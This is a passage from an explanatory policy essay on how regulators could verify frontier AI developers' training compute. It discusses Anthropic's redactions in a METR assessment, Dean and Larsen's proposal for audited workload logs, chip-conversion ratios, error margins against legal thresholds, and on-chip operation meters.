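Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR extensive access to study how much AI speeds up research at the company. In METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

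There is a safety argument as well as a commercial one for keeping training methods confidential. If publishing them helps every developer move faster, it could work against a law meant to reduce the risks from advanced models.

The case for disclosure is that the public otherwise has to take a company's word on whether a law applies to it. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that developers should do everything possible to narrow the gap between what they know and what the public knows. In the same post, quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), it called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. That is true when a company rents its chips, but less so when it makes and operates them.

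Developers have a much stronger argument for keeping the inputs secret than for keeping the total secret, because many combinations of model size and data give the same number of operations. Anthropic has already said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations. Publishing a total to one significant figure, or only which thresholds a model exceeds, would reveal little more than that.

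The regulator could still see the inputs in confidence. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets in the documentation it receives. In its review, METR couldn't publish some of the evidence, but it was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. An auditor of training compute could do the same, confirming that a total was accurate to within 10% without publishing the number of parameters. Readers would have to trust the auditor's check rather than the developer's word alone.

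### Proposals for audited compute records

Anthropic's September 2026 measurements are a first step toward regular reporting. They include how the company divides its compute among kinds of work, such as the 6% for safety research. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations, who would have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams and would monitor these measurements.

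If a company reports that 20% of its chips were used for training, readers can't calculate a model's training compute from that share alone. They also need the number of chips, the length of the period, the utilization and which model the work was for. Evaluators with access to the underlying logs could calculate a total for each model, although Anthropic's list of measurements doesn't include such a total.

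Dean and Larsen's more detailed proposal, from November 2026, is to log every workload. Logs for research jobs would list the code and data sets used. Logs for jobs that run a model would give the number of tokens and, when the job serves customers or internal users, whether the output feeds into training.

That last entry would help with some of the hardest questions about what counts, because it could separate text that a developer later trained on from text generated only for a test. The log would also include the number of tokens generated in rollouts, so an auditor could calculate that stage's compute from the token count and model size instead of guessing chip utilization.

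The company would then convert all its chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100 hours, sort the work into categories and estimate how much time the chips spent idle. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks. In each report, the company would explain its method, estimate the error and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it says don't improve its models' capabilities. A project's chance of being sampled would be proportional to its compute. A third-party auditor would verify the report.

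Companies would also have to publish the ratios they use to convert between types of chip, which may be the most useful part of the proposal for custom chips. The table shows what the ratios would be if companies based them on the dense peak speeds given earlier.

| Chip | One chip in H100 equivalents, BF16 | One chip in H100 equivalents, FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Ironwood | 2.3 | 2.3 |
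| Trainium3 | 0.68 | 1.27 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The number format changes the result by a factor of about two for TPU v5p and Trainium3, in opposite directions, and makes no difference for Ironwood and the GB200. If the company published a ratio of 1.27 for Trainium3, outsiders could tell that it had used the FP8 peak, and they could object if they knew that the work was in BF16.

The logs have no separate fields for number format or utilization, and they would need both to support a count of operations. One of Dean and Larsen's sample entries is a research job that used 96,000 chip-hours on GB200s. That comes to 2.6 × 10^23 operations at 30% of the BF16 peak, or twice as many at 30% of the FP8 peak. An auditor might find the format in the code, but a separate field would be simpler.

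Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, and that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a single training run, that would be well within the European margin of 30%. But if the 6% refers to all of a company's compute, the error could be larger than the entire run. Google DeepMind could pass 10^26 operations in 90 days with 1.4% of its end-of-2025 capacity, so a 6% error could hide four such runs. An audit for a legal threshold would have to track individual models as well as company-wide shares.

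Dean and Larsen recommend that companies start by including the reports in their SB 53 frontier AI frameworks. They suggest later moving the reports to financial disclosures or a legal requirement with stronger penalties, to give executives more reason to check the figures internally.

In principle, the chips could include meters that count their own operations. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but Nvidia didn't design them as secure evidence for a regulator. No one has a working prototype of a meter built for that purpose. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough, so regulators probably couldn't rely on them before 2032. Google would also design the meter for its own TPUs, so an independent engineer would have to inspect it before anyone else could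 treat its count as evidence.
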